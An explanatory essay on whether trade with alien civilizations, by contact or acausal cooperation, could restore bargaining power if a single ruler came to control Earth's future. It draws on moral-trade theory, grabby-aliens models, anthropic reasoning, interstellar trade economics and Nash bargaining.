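# Trade with other civilizations as a remedy for concentrated power on Earth

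## How concentrated power ends bargaining, and how outsiders might restore it

In writing about the long-term future, concentration of power means that one person, small group or AI system controls most of what civilization on Earth produces and most of what it could later reach in space. In the extreme case, a sole ruler controls all of it, and people whose values the ruler ignores would have nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment of what they care about. The obvious response is to prevent this. A more speculative idea is that, if prevention fails, outsiders might make bargaining possible again, either through contact with an alien civilization or through a form of cooperation with distant agents that requires no contact. This idea depends on an account of how people who disagree about morality can trade.

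### Moral trade and why it needs more than one owner

In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that help the poor. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to such charities, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Several hundred dollars a year now go to the cause Paul cares about, in exchange for a small inconvenience to him, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering for a modest sum. Both think the world is better for the arrangement, even though they still disagree about what matters morally.

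This is moral trade, an exchange that each party accepts because it makes the world better according to that party's moral view. Ord's definition also includes mixed cases, such as Victoria paying someone with no moral interest in the matter to stop eating meat. Mixed cases matter because a sole ruler may have no moral aims to satisfy.

Ord analyses such deals by giving every available option two scores, one for each party's moral view. The default is the option that results if the parties make no deal. Free trade can reach only options that at least one party prefers to the default and neither considers worse. Suppose Paul controlled Victoria's income as well as his own. He would send as much of it as he liked to poverty charities and go on eating meat. The default would already be the best option on his view, so any concession to Victoria would make the outcome worse on that view, and she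 would have nothing to offer him in return.

A sole ruler is in Paul's position with respect to everyone else. The ruler's subjects could still plead or persuade, but they would have nothing to bargain with. People without property have usually been able to bargain by withholding their labour, but that may not last. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, describes a world after AGI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do) in which human labour has no economic value.

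The ruler might share out of generosity, but there seems to be little reason to count on that as a substitute for bargaining power. Personal comforts satiate quickly, so someone with nearly unlimited wealth might spend the surplus on altruistic ends. Forethought accepts that the surplus will go to whichever wishes satiate most slowly, but points out that these need not be altruistic. A person might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. Today's billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought calls this weak evidence, and it does seem weak, because billionaires may keep some of their wealth to compete with one another, and a sole ruler would have no rivals on Earth.

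### What a minority could secure by trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the pessimistic premise that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value the future could have. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes their essay, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. If the range is that narrow, people will probably miss it unless somebody aims for it.

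The authors doubt that most people will reach the correct moral view. If there are objective moral facts, the correct view would probably seem alien to most people, and those who learned it might not care to act on it, or might avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people with different starting intuitions have no obvious reason to converge. In that case, "correct" can mean whatever view a person would hold after ideal reflection. The authors therefore place more hope in a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million weighted by power, who reach the correct view and trade with everyone else.

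Such a minority could do surprisingly well. If most people wanted a familiar, common-sense utopia and a small group were total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Each group would then get a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Advanced AI might also make such deals easier. Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade today, and Forethought expects that superintelligent systems could draw up unbreakable contracts and search for bargains with almost no effort.

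It is less clear how small a share the majority would accept. In a forum discussion of the post *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, one participant suggested that utilitarians with 5 percent of the seats in a parliament of moral views might get more than half of what they want, provided the other members were easy to satisfy. Another doubted that an easily satisfied party with equal power would accept a small share, since it might well demand half the resources. The same participant allowed that the two sides might find a better deal, in which the easily satisfied party gets extra security and the other gets more resources in expectation. That deal seems more likely if both sides bargain competently, since the easily satisfied party has little use for extra galaxies except to trade them.

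Such bargaining requires the minority to hold some power. Forethought lists concentration of power as a major barrier, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. Suppose, for example, that one person in a thousand holds that view and the powerful are picked by chance. A group of 10,000 will almost certainly include somebody who holds it, while a group of ten has about a 1 percent chance. In reality the powerful aren't picked by chance, and the way they are selected could make them more or less likely to hold the correct view. Under a single ruler, bargaining ends, because a ruler who holds the correct view has no need to trade for it, and if the ruler doesn't hold it, nobody else has anything to trade.

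MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would, under good conditions, work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. If those readers are right, little is lost and an outside remedy is unnecessary. But the reasons to doubt that people would converge on what is truly valuable apply as much to a dictator as to anyone else, and a dictator faces less pressure to listen to others.

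### Linear values, easily satisfied values and hybrid goods

The galaxy bargain works because one side gets nearly everything it wants from one galaxy and would gain little from a second. For people with linear values, twice the resources are twice as good, however much they already have. Total utilitarianism is usually linear, and so is a desire to own as many galaxies as possible. A generous division cannot satisfy two parties with linear values, because every galaxy that one receives is a full loss to the other.

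Their best hope is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that satisfies two different value systems nearly fully. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

Forethought gives no figure for what such a deal could be worth, but a simple example can illustrate the gains. Two parties with linear values each own half of a stock of interchangeable resources, and each would get a value of 1 if the whole stock went to its own ideal use. Without trade, each gets 1/2. If they put everything into a hybrid good that is a fraction *h* as good as each party's ideal, each gets *h*. Both gain only if *h* is greater than 1/2, and since *h* cannot exceed 1, the deal can at most double each party's value. A hybrid good 70 percent as good as either ideal would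 multiply each party's value by 1.4.

The limit of two depends on the equal split. In general, a party that owns a share *s* of the resources can gain at most a factor of 1/*s*. The owner of 1 percent could in principle gain a hundredfold, but the owner of 99 percent could gain only about 1 percent. A sole ruler has a share of 1, so it can gain nothing unless resources it does not own become available.

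The limit also holds only if the resources are interchangeable. If each party owns what the other wants more, the gains can be larger. Forethought expects some such differences to survive even in a very advanced society. One group might want rocky planets to live on, or care especially about our solar system, while another does not. Groups might also differ in patience, or in their attitude to risks that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

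Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse think large mutual gains between linear views are unlikely. The most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific, and a compromise between two such designs may be poor by both standards. Similar values can even make compromise harder. Two people who both value worship but disagree about which deity to worship may find no activity that serves both, though either could easily trade with someone who cares about the environment.

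How well linear values fare therefore depends heavily on how much their holders own before trade begins. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in *N* has altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, then about 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences are altruists. This advantage is useful when power is widely spread, but it doesn't help under a sole ruler with other values, because altruists then start with no share at all.

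### Two routes from outside

An outside civilization could become the missing bargaining partner in one of two ways. In causal trade, the parties can exchange signals and goods or use force against each other, and each can see at least some of what the other does. In acausal cooperation, the parties have no contact, but each promotes the other's values because of what its own choice implies about the other's choice. Two civilizations that reason in much the same way might each treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other has decided to cooperate too. Whether this inference is sound is much disputed, but if it is, a ruler could have trading partners without being in contact with any other civilization.

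A version of this idea appears in the discussion of the post *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*. The exchange dates from 2021 or later, because the post mentions research at Anthropic, an AI company founded that year. One participant had argued that a future in which a single agent holds nearly all influence is more likely than a compromise among several. Another replied, "more speculatively", that acausal trade might enable and encourage compromise "even if each world is unipolar" (dominated by one power), provided that the rulers of different worlds do not mostly converge on the same values, which would leave them little to exchange. The first participant wondered whether rulers with easily satisfied values would take much interest in such trade, but took no position. Nobody worked out why a ruler would give anything up or who would benefit, so the idea is better read as a conjecture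 than as an argument.

### What an outside remedy would need

Either route helps the people whose values a ruler neglects only if four conditions all hold, so serious doubt about any one of them limits how useful the remedy is.

A partner must exist and must have some link to the ruler. MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, or intelligence never evolved here again, there would be a chance of around 50 percent that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. This is better evidence that partners exist than that they would make contact with a ruler who already occupies the region. He adds that an AI civilization that had replaced humanity would plausibly keep aliens out, though it might still trade with them across a border. Distance is no obstacle to acausal cooperation, where the link is a similarity in how the two parties make decisions.

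The ruler must also gain something from the trade, and it can gain only from what outsiders control, because it already uses every resource on Earth's side as it likes best. An easily satisfied ruler could give up a great deal with little loss, but may want nothing that outsiders have. A ruler with linear values always wants more, so it also counts every concession as a real loss. If the trade is acausal, the ruler must also care about what happens in places it can never see or affect, unless there are goods that many agents value wherever they appear.

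A trade that benefits both sides may do nothing for anyone else, so the partner must want the neglected values advanced. Ord says that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the views of those who take part, and that it can make the world worse by the views of those who do not. He thinks this harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits as long as people of all views trade enough. Under a sole ruler that condition fails by definition, because the people with neglected values are not trading. If an alien civilization wanted only monuments to its own history, for example, it and the ruler could both gain from trade without helping anyone else.

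Finally, threats must not cancel out the gains from trade. A party that can offer benefits can often also threaten harm. In Forethought's example, Alice does not care about animals and Bob does, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been part of it. The overall harm from threats depends heavily on how much bad outcomes count against good ones. MacAskill supposes that 1 percent of all resources goes into carrying out threats of the worst kind. The future then loses only 2 percentage points of its value if goods and bads weigh equally, but it is worse than nothing overall if bads weigh a hundred times as much.

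## Whether another civilization will ever be within reach

Trade by contact requires a partner near enough to reach. Whether one exists depends on how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, and on how many other civilizations arise in that region. Physicists understand the first fairly well, but nobody knows the second, and serious estimates range from almost certainly none to almost certainly many.

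### How far travel and signals can go

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the space between such groups of galaxies keeps growing. If a galaxy is distant enough, the gap grows faster than light can close it. A probe or radio message sent there today would never arrive, although we can still see the galaxy by light that left it billions of years ago.

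*Concluding Perspective*, a 2001 essay on cosmology, describes a succession of horizons, one of which hides galaxies whose light will never reach us. The boundary that matters for contact is much closer. It encloses the region that something leaving Earth now could still reach. Toby Ord mapped this region in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and Tristan Cook, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), follows him in giving it about 4.5 percent of the volume of the observable universe. If the observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, a sphere with 4.5 percent of its volume extends about 16 billion. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate of 2 trillion galaxies in the universe. If 4.5 percent of them are in the reachable region, that is about 90 billion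 galaxies.

A civilization that wants a reply to its message can only contact others within half the reachable radius, because the signal has to travel out and back. That sphere holds about 0.6 percent of the observable universe. But two civilizations that expand towards each other can meet even if neither could have reached the other's home. If both expand at close to the speed of light, they could start up to twice the reachable radius apart, and a sphere with that larger radius holds about 36 percent of the observable universe.

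These regions shrink with time. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) concludes that if a cosmological constant drives the universe's expansion, as evidence at the time suggested, later observers will be able to see less and less. The same physics applies within a single civilization that spreads far enough, which is the subject of Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). A sole ruler's most distant settlements could eventually lose contact with the ruler and become separate owners, but they would not help anyone else if the ruler had fixed its own values in them before sending them out.

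### Multiplying uncertainties instead of best guesses

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life at each one should have produced many civilizations, yet we see none. People usually approach this puzzle with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, and the lifetime of a civilization.

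Naudé thinks humanity is almost certainly not alone. He notes that if intelligent life arose on only 1 percent of Earth-like planets, the universe would contain billions of civilizations. But no evidence favors 1 percent in particular, and the true figure could be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a toy example to show how much uncertainty about each factor matters. Suppose the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The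 average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for much of it.

The ranges for the real factors are far wider. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has or how improbable the decisive reactions are. They centre their distribution on a generous value, one origin of life per habitable planet, and still find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead randomly combine values from earlier publications, the chances fall to 30 and 10 percent.

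"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then updates its estimates to reflect that we see no aliens. This raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 percent, and in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 percent. The ranges are wide because some observations change the estimate much more than others. The lack of signals from nearby stars adds only a few percentage points. The highest figures come from the absence of any lasting settlement in our part of the galaxy, so they depend on the assumption that some civilizations would have spread and that we would have noticed.

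The reachable region is only a small part of the observable universe, so we are at least as likely to be alone in it today as in the observable universe as a whole. Civilizations that have yet to arise improve the chance of finding a trading partner, since one that does not exist today could still meet a ruler in a billion years.

### Inferring neighbours from how early we appeared

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from when humanity appeared. They suppose that life had to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time *T* grows as *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

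Humanity seems to have appeared oddly early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer, and the hard-steps rule strongly favours planets that have had more time, so most civilizations should appear long after now. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1 percent of civilizations in the paper's standard case. The paper's proposed explanation is that civilizations face a deadline for appearing. Expanding civilizations, called "loud" or "grabby", spread through space and visibly change what they occupy. If they will soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise later in an empty region, so any that finds itself in one must be early.

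The model has three parameters. One is the power *n*, which corresponds to the number of hard steps. When a planet completes these steps in time, the steps and the time left over tend to divide its habitable period about evenly. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, and the roughly 1.1 billion that remain imply about four steps. Life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion years, which implies twelve or thirteen. Hanson and his colleagues use six as a middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

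Another parameter sets how early civilizations of this kind start to appear. They estimate it by treating our present date as a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations begin. The remaining parameter is the speed of expansion. On average, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied when such a civilization begins, so if expansion were slow, we would see huge alien regions in our sky. But if expansion is nearly as fast as light, almost any civilization we could see would already have arrived, and we would not be here to look. An empty sky therefore suggests fast expansion, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly.

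Given these three numbers, the model predicts about one expanding civilization per million galaxies. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and if our descendants also expand, they would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilizations, which stay at home or die out, are unlikely to provide an earlier trading partner. Even if each lasted a million years, we should expect one other civilization to be active in our galaxy now only if quiet civilizations outnumbered expanding ones by more than ten million to one.

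### Objections to the expanding-civilization model

Perhaps the date of our appearance needs no explanation. If planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, few civilizations will appear late and our date is ordinary. Such planets may keep one face turned to their star, suffer violent flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and his colleagues reply that these problems would have to rule out small stars almost entirely, not just make them less favourable. They also think the objection assumes that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's, whereas ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of these problems. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that small stars have not been ruled out. The one planet we know to have advanced life orbits the Sun, which is larger and shorter-lived than those stars.

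Another doubt is whether civilizations would keep expanding for billions of years. One reply is that species and cultures on Earth have tended to enter new territory when they could, and that selection favours groups that do so, whatever their motives. Only a few civilizations need to behave this way to fill the universe. This argument seems persuasive for a civilization with many competing factions, but it is weaker for one under a sole ruler, who could forbid settlement. If concentrated power is the usual fate of advanced civilizations, fewer of them may expand than the argument implies.

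It is also not obvious that today's date is evidence about when expanding civilizations begin, since we may never become one. The authors argue that it is, even if our descendants stay at home. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging from the way things bounce that you could jump 1.3 metres, which teaches you something about the planet's gravity even if you never jump. But the comparison assumes that Earth is typical of the places where expansion could begin, which the skeptic may not accept.

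*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a more recent challenge. It accepts that civilizations which visibly use the energy of a whole galaxy are rare or absent, but argues that machines could expand without drawing attention. On this view, the grabby-aliens calculation still limits how densely such civilizations can be spread, but an empty-looking sky no longer shows that their territory is empty. Hanson and his colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that if alien regions look only slightly different from the rest, their model survives, but we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the sky. Expansion could then be slower, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky. The model still assumes that we would notice if we were inside such a region. If that is wrong, a potential partner could already be close by, although one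 that hides so well may have little interest in trade.

### What our own existence is evidence for

The estimates also differ because philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, usually within some class such as members of civilizations like ours. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which makes theories with more observers in your position more probable. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and one implies a thousand times as many civilizations in our situation as the other. Self-indication raises the odds in favour of that theory to a thousand to one, while self-sampling leaves them even as long as both theories make our situation equally typical.

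Self-indication favours more crowded universes, but the empty sky is evidence against very crowded ones, where somebody would probably have reached us already. Together, these considerations point to a density close to the highest that our observations allow. Ord asked S. Jay Olson, whose earlier models inspired the one by Hanson's group, how self-indication would change his conclusions. Olson took up the question in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). The two then worked together on *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), which examines what such a search would imply about human survival and travel speed.

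Cook applied the competing rules to one model, starting from assumptions similar to one of the distributions in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Under self-indication, he finds it almost certain that our future will contain many expanding civilizations within reach of our influence. Under self-sampling, he is about 85 percent confident that it will contain none. The Center on Long-Term Risk report describes the self-sampling result as a rejection of Hanson's, even though Hanson's group implicitly used the same rule. The two results differ because of how they treat the habitability of planets around long-lived stars. Self-sampling favours theories that make our early date typical. Our date would be typical if expanding civilizations cut off late arrivals, or if long-lived stars had no inhabited planets, and Cook's model allows for both. If he assumes that planets around long-lived stars can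 support advanced life, self-sampling also makes neighbours likely.

The usual complaint against self-indication is that it lets a philosopher settle questions of physics or biology from an armchair, by preferring whichever theory has more observers. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* accepts such a conclusion. If life can travel between stars, a universe where it does so might contain a billion times more civilizations, so we probably live in such a universe and should expect many planets with life in our own galaxy. A critic may see this as a reason to distrust self-indication, but self-sampling gives answers that depend on which observers are counted in the same class, and there is no agreed way to choose.

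One can also leave one's beliefs alone and count copies only when making decisions. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, a choice made here is made by all of them, and there are more of them in universes where civilizations are common. Cook finds that someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should then act as if neighbours exist, just as they would under self-indication. Someone who wants the highest average wellbeing should act much as they would under self-sampling. He adds that such a person might still act as if neighbours exist if they expected a great deal of trade with them, since doing so would bring benefits only in universes where there is somebody to trade with.

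### From density to a number of neighbours

Suppose an average of *D* expanding civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe. The reachable region has 4.5 percent of that volume, so we should expect 0.045 × *D* of them there. If they are scattered independently, the chance that the region contains none is *e*<sup>−0.045*D*</sup>.

Of Cook's two sample universes, the one that best fits the evidence in his simulations has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per observable universe, and the one in which a total utilitarian's decisions matter most has about 150. Hanson's group counts 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, leaving out the very smallest, so about 37 billion galaxies are within reach instead of 90 billion. At the group's density of one civilization per million galaxies, that comes to about 37,000 civilizations. The following figures are a rough illustration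 and do not come from any of these authors.

| Density of expanding civilizations | Expected number within reach | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per observable universe (hypothetical) | 0.045 | 96% |
| 15 per observable universe (hypothetical) | 0.7 | 51% |
| 150 per observable universe (Center on Long-Term Risk) | 7 | 0.1% |
| 7,000 per observable universe (Center on Long-Term Risk) | 315 | practically zero |
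| 1 per million galaxies (Hanson and colleagues) | 37,000 | practically zero |

The last figure would fall to about 1,200 if each civilization ended up with 30 million galaxies, the top of the range that Hanson's group gives. A ruler from Earth would border only the nearest few civilizations, whose territory would block the way to the rest. The count leaves out civilizations that begin outside the reachable region and expand towards us, and including them would multiply the numbers by up to eight.

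The chance of having no neighbour falls from 96 percent to almost nothing as the density rises from 1 to 150, a little over two orders of magnitude. Our uncertainty about the density covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so the true value is unlikely to fall within that narrow range. Most likely there is either nobody within reach or more than enough partners, and the disagreement between Cook and Hanson's group about the density mainly affects when contact would happen.

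The probability of the crowded case therefore depends largely on the choice of rule. Giving equal weight to Cook's two results puts the chance of neighbours at a little under 60 percent, not far from MacAskill's guess of around 50 percent that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if we did not. MacAskill suggested in a 2023 exchange, quoted in Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, that the figure could reasonably be as high as 90 percent. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect, though he called the alternative quite plausible. Given this disagreement, an estimate near 50 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about which rule is right.

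### How much others would take without us

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché (2025) estimates what share of the resources a civilization from Earth could claim would go to others if it never expanded. His best estimate, derived from Cook's simulations, is 84 percent. Reading one of Cook's graphs by eye, he finds that about 18 percent of the resources would be lost without us, and measuring the area in pixels gives 16 percent. A more conservative estimate uses Finnveden's 2019 model, in which Earth's civilization gets about 5 percent of the region it could reach. Without us, 36 percent of that share would stay unclaimed, so others would recover 64 percent.

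Riché weights each possible universe by how much our decisions would matter there, so the 84 percent is not the probability that aliens exist. The weighting assumes that we want the greatest total value and that our choices count through all our exact copies as well as through ourselves. Crowded universes contain more copies and therefore get more weight. If we count only the direct effects of our own actions, universes in which our descendants are alone matter most, because they have the most resources there. On that assumption, Riché finds the hypothesis mostly wrong, with an upper limit of 50 percent on Cook's figures and 1 percent on Finnveden's.

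He also guesses that some stars would burn out before a later owner could use them, lowering the estimate to about 79 percent. Earth could raise the estimate, since it has perhaps one or two billion habitable years left and might produce another civilization if ours died out. Both adjustments are small compared with the difference between 84 percent and less than half, which depends on a dispute in decision theory that astronomical evidence cannot settle.

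If the high estimate is right, other civilizations could also reach most of the resources a sole ruler could take. Eventual contact would then be likely, and the neighbours would have a reason to care about what the ruler does. The estimate does not show that they would use the resources well, which depends on their values.

### When contact would come

Even the optimistic models put contact very far in the future. In the slower of two scenarios from Hanson's group, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, our descendants meet aliens between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now in the middle half of outcomes. In the faster scenario, with twelve hard steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, that range is about 190 to 880 million years. In the earliest 1 percent of outcomes, they meet within 19 million years in the slower scenario and within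 6 million in the faster one.

Light from an expanding civilization would reach Earth before its travellers did, so a ruler would probably see the civilization before meeting it. In Cook's more crowded scenario, the median wait until one becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years, and the chance that this happens in the next century is about one in twenty million. In the sparser scenario, the median wait is 20 billion years, longer than the present age of the universe.

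Unless quiet machines are already nearby, contact with another civilization won't help people who live under a sole ruler in the coming centuries. If it ever helps their values, the ruler will by then have held its territory for at least millions of years, and more probably for hundreds of millions or billions. How much could still be bargained over would depend on what the ruler had already used up or made impossible to change.

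## What two civilizations could exchange, and on what terms

Suppose a ruler from Earth one day holds territory bordering another civilization, whose home may be millions of light years away. The two could trade only what is worth sending across such a distance, and the terms would depend on how well each would do without a deal.

### The price of delay

In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, the economist Paul Krugman (2010) imagines a merchant on the distant planet Trantor. The merchant buys a cargo, takes *N* years to carry it to Earth, exchanges it for Earth goods and takes another *N* years to bring them home. The money could instead have spent those 2*N* years in a bond on Trantor, earning interest at rate *r*, so the trip pays only if the returning goods are worth at least (1 + *r*)<sup>2*N*</sup> times the original outlay. If merchants compete until none earns more than the bond would,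 and shipping has no other cost, Earth goods will be that many times as expensive on Trantor, relative to Trantor's own goods, as they are on Earth. A merchant who travels at nearly the speed of light ages by much less than 2*N* years, but this doesn't lower the required return, because the bond earns interest for all the time that passes on Trantor.

Krugman wrote the paper in 1978 and called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". Its reasoning is sound, although *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) counts it among influential joke papers. If two planets are 100 light years apart and ships travel at almost the speed of light, a round trip takes about 200 years. Over that time, interest of 1 percent a year multiplies the relative price by about 7, and 5 percent multiplies it by about 17,000. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years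 away, so a round trip takes at least 5 million years. Interest of 0.000014 percent a year would double the price over that time.

A very old civilization might have interest rates that low. Interest rates reflect what else one could do with the resources, and a ruler that has already built most of what it wants may have few better uses for them. Krugman's other assumptions are harder to accept. His investors forecast prices perfectly over any length of time, and his argument requires traders to honour bonds bought on another planet centuries earlier. Hickman (2018), in *Potential Issues for Interplanetary and Interstellar Trade*, warns that distance threatens a common currency and the enforcement of government debts.

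### What is left to trade

Hickman expects distance to reduce nearly all trade to intangible goods. Information suits such trade because it travels at the speed of light and the sender keeps a copy, so nobody loses the use of a cargo in transit. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) mentions stories, songs, art and records of historic events, and suggests that people could also travel as data. It adds that a probe carrying the data in physical form would be better if a transmission would take more than 100,000 years.

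It is less clear that a ruler would pay much for information. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, a forum post about dangers that could destroy a galactic civilization, argues that all technologically mature civilizations should know about the same amount about the physical world. If so, they would have little science to teach each other and could offer mostly art, history and news of their own regions. Information is also awkward to sell, because buyers can't judge it before they see it and have no need to pay afterwards. Hickman worries that trade could spread harmful ideas, and a cautious ruler might refuse to listen for that reason.

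Restraint could be worth more. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* describes a race in which every party burns resources to claim space faster, although all of them would prefer to go slower. An agreed border would save the resources burned in the race, and a peace agreement would save those spent on weapons and defences. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips should accept such a deal, because resources burned for speed can't be made into paperclips. But Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake and so have no reason to accept limits on the race.

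The largest trades might involve no shipping. A civilization that cares about what exists in another's territory can ask the other to build what it wants there. *Acausal Now*, a blog post by Christopher King, gives an example in which aliens who value giant cubes pay human companies to build them on Earth, and humans spend the money on mosquito nets. King expects investors on both sides to buy shares in each other's companies, until the combined economy serves a mixture of human and alien values, weighted by the resources each side's companies are likely to gather. This arrangement works because many people own property and some give to charity. Under a sole ruler, the aliens could buy only from the ruler, who would decide what to ask for in return.

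A simple swap of this kind achieves nothing if both sides are equally good at making both goods. The ruler would give up one monument of its own for every alien monument it built, and would get one back. Both sides gain if they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make the other. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a study of deterrence between civilizations, argues that this principle, called comparative advantage, should hold even if one side is far more advanced. The weaker side can still specialize in whatever it gives up least to produce. Both sides can also gain from a hybrid good that serves both sets of values.

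### How they would divide the gains

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Neither will accept less, so it limits the possible deals but doesn't determine which one they will reach. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that economists still use, now called the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. It follows from four conditions: the parties never choose a deal if both would prefer another, parties in identical positions get equal results, changing the units used to measure either party's value doesn't change the deal, and removing an option they would not have chosen doesn't change it either.

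Suppose the ruler and its neighbour each own 100 units of resources, and each values only its own good, wherever it exists. Without a deal, each turns its 100 units into 100 units of value. If a hybrid good gives each side 90 percent of full value per unit, and both put everything into it, each gets 0.9 × 200 = 180. Each gains 80, and no other deal gives a larger product of their gains. If the hybrid good gives only 50 percent of full value, each gets 0.5 × 200 = 100, the same as without a deal.

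These gains depend on the ruler wanting ever more of whatever it values. A ruler that already had 99 percent of everything it could want could gain at most another 1 percent or so, however much its neighbour offered. Strong defences also make promises of peace less valuable. If the ruler spends 5 of its 100 units on defences that no attacker can break, a perfectly reliable peace would save it only those 5 units. Such a ruler loses little by refusing to talk, so its neighbour has little influence over how it treats anyone.

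A weak ruler has much less bargaining power. Suppose its neighbour could conquer all its territory in a war that destroyed 10 units. Without a deal, the neighbour would get 190 and the ruler would get nothing. A deal could save the 10 units. Under the Nash solution with the better hybrid good, 50 units go into the hybrid good and 150 into the neighbour's own good, so the neighbour gets 195 and the ruler gets 45.

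| Invented example | Without a deal (ruler / neighbour) | Nash solution (ruler / neighbour) |
|---|---|---|
| Both secure, hybrid good at 90% | 100 / 100 | 180 / 180 |
| Both secure, hybrid good at 50% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neighbour can conquer, hybrid good at 90% | 0 / 190 | 45 / 195 |
| Neighbour can conquer, hybrid good at 50% | 0 / 190 | 5 / 195 |

The ruler may not be able to keep even the 45 units. To avoid the war, it would have to let its neighbour take over most of its territory, and nothing would then stop the neighbour from taking the rest. If the neighbour can't commit in advance to leaving the rest alone, the ruler may as well fight. Comparative advantage doesn't protect the ruler either, because it shows that trade is better than isolation, while a strong neighbour will compare trade with conquest.

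Conquest would end the ruler's monopoly on power, but it would help the people the ruler ignores only if the conqueror happened to share their values. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to think that those with the correct moral views are more likely to win a contest of force.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The argument that defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between galaxies starts with distance. As far as known physics goes, a civilization that used the energy of a whole galaxy could focus about 10<sup>35</sup> watts of laser light on a small region of a neighbouring galaxy. That would tear a planet like Earth apart within a few thousandths of a second, without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda would be aiming by light that left our galaxy 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move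 predictably enough to be hit after such a delay, but a defender could survive by spreading out among billions of habitats that change course at random.

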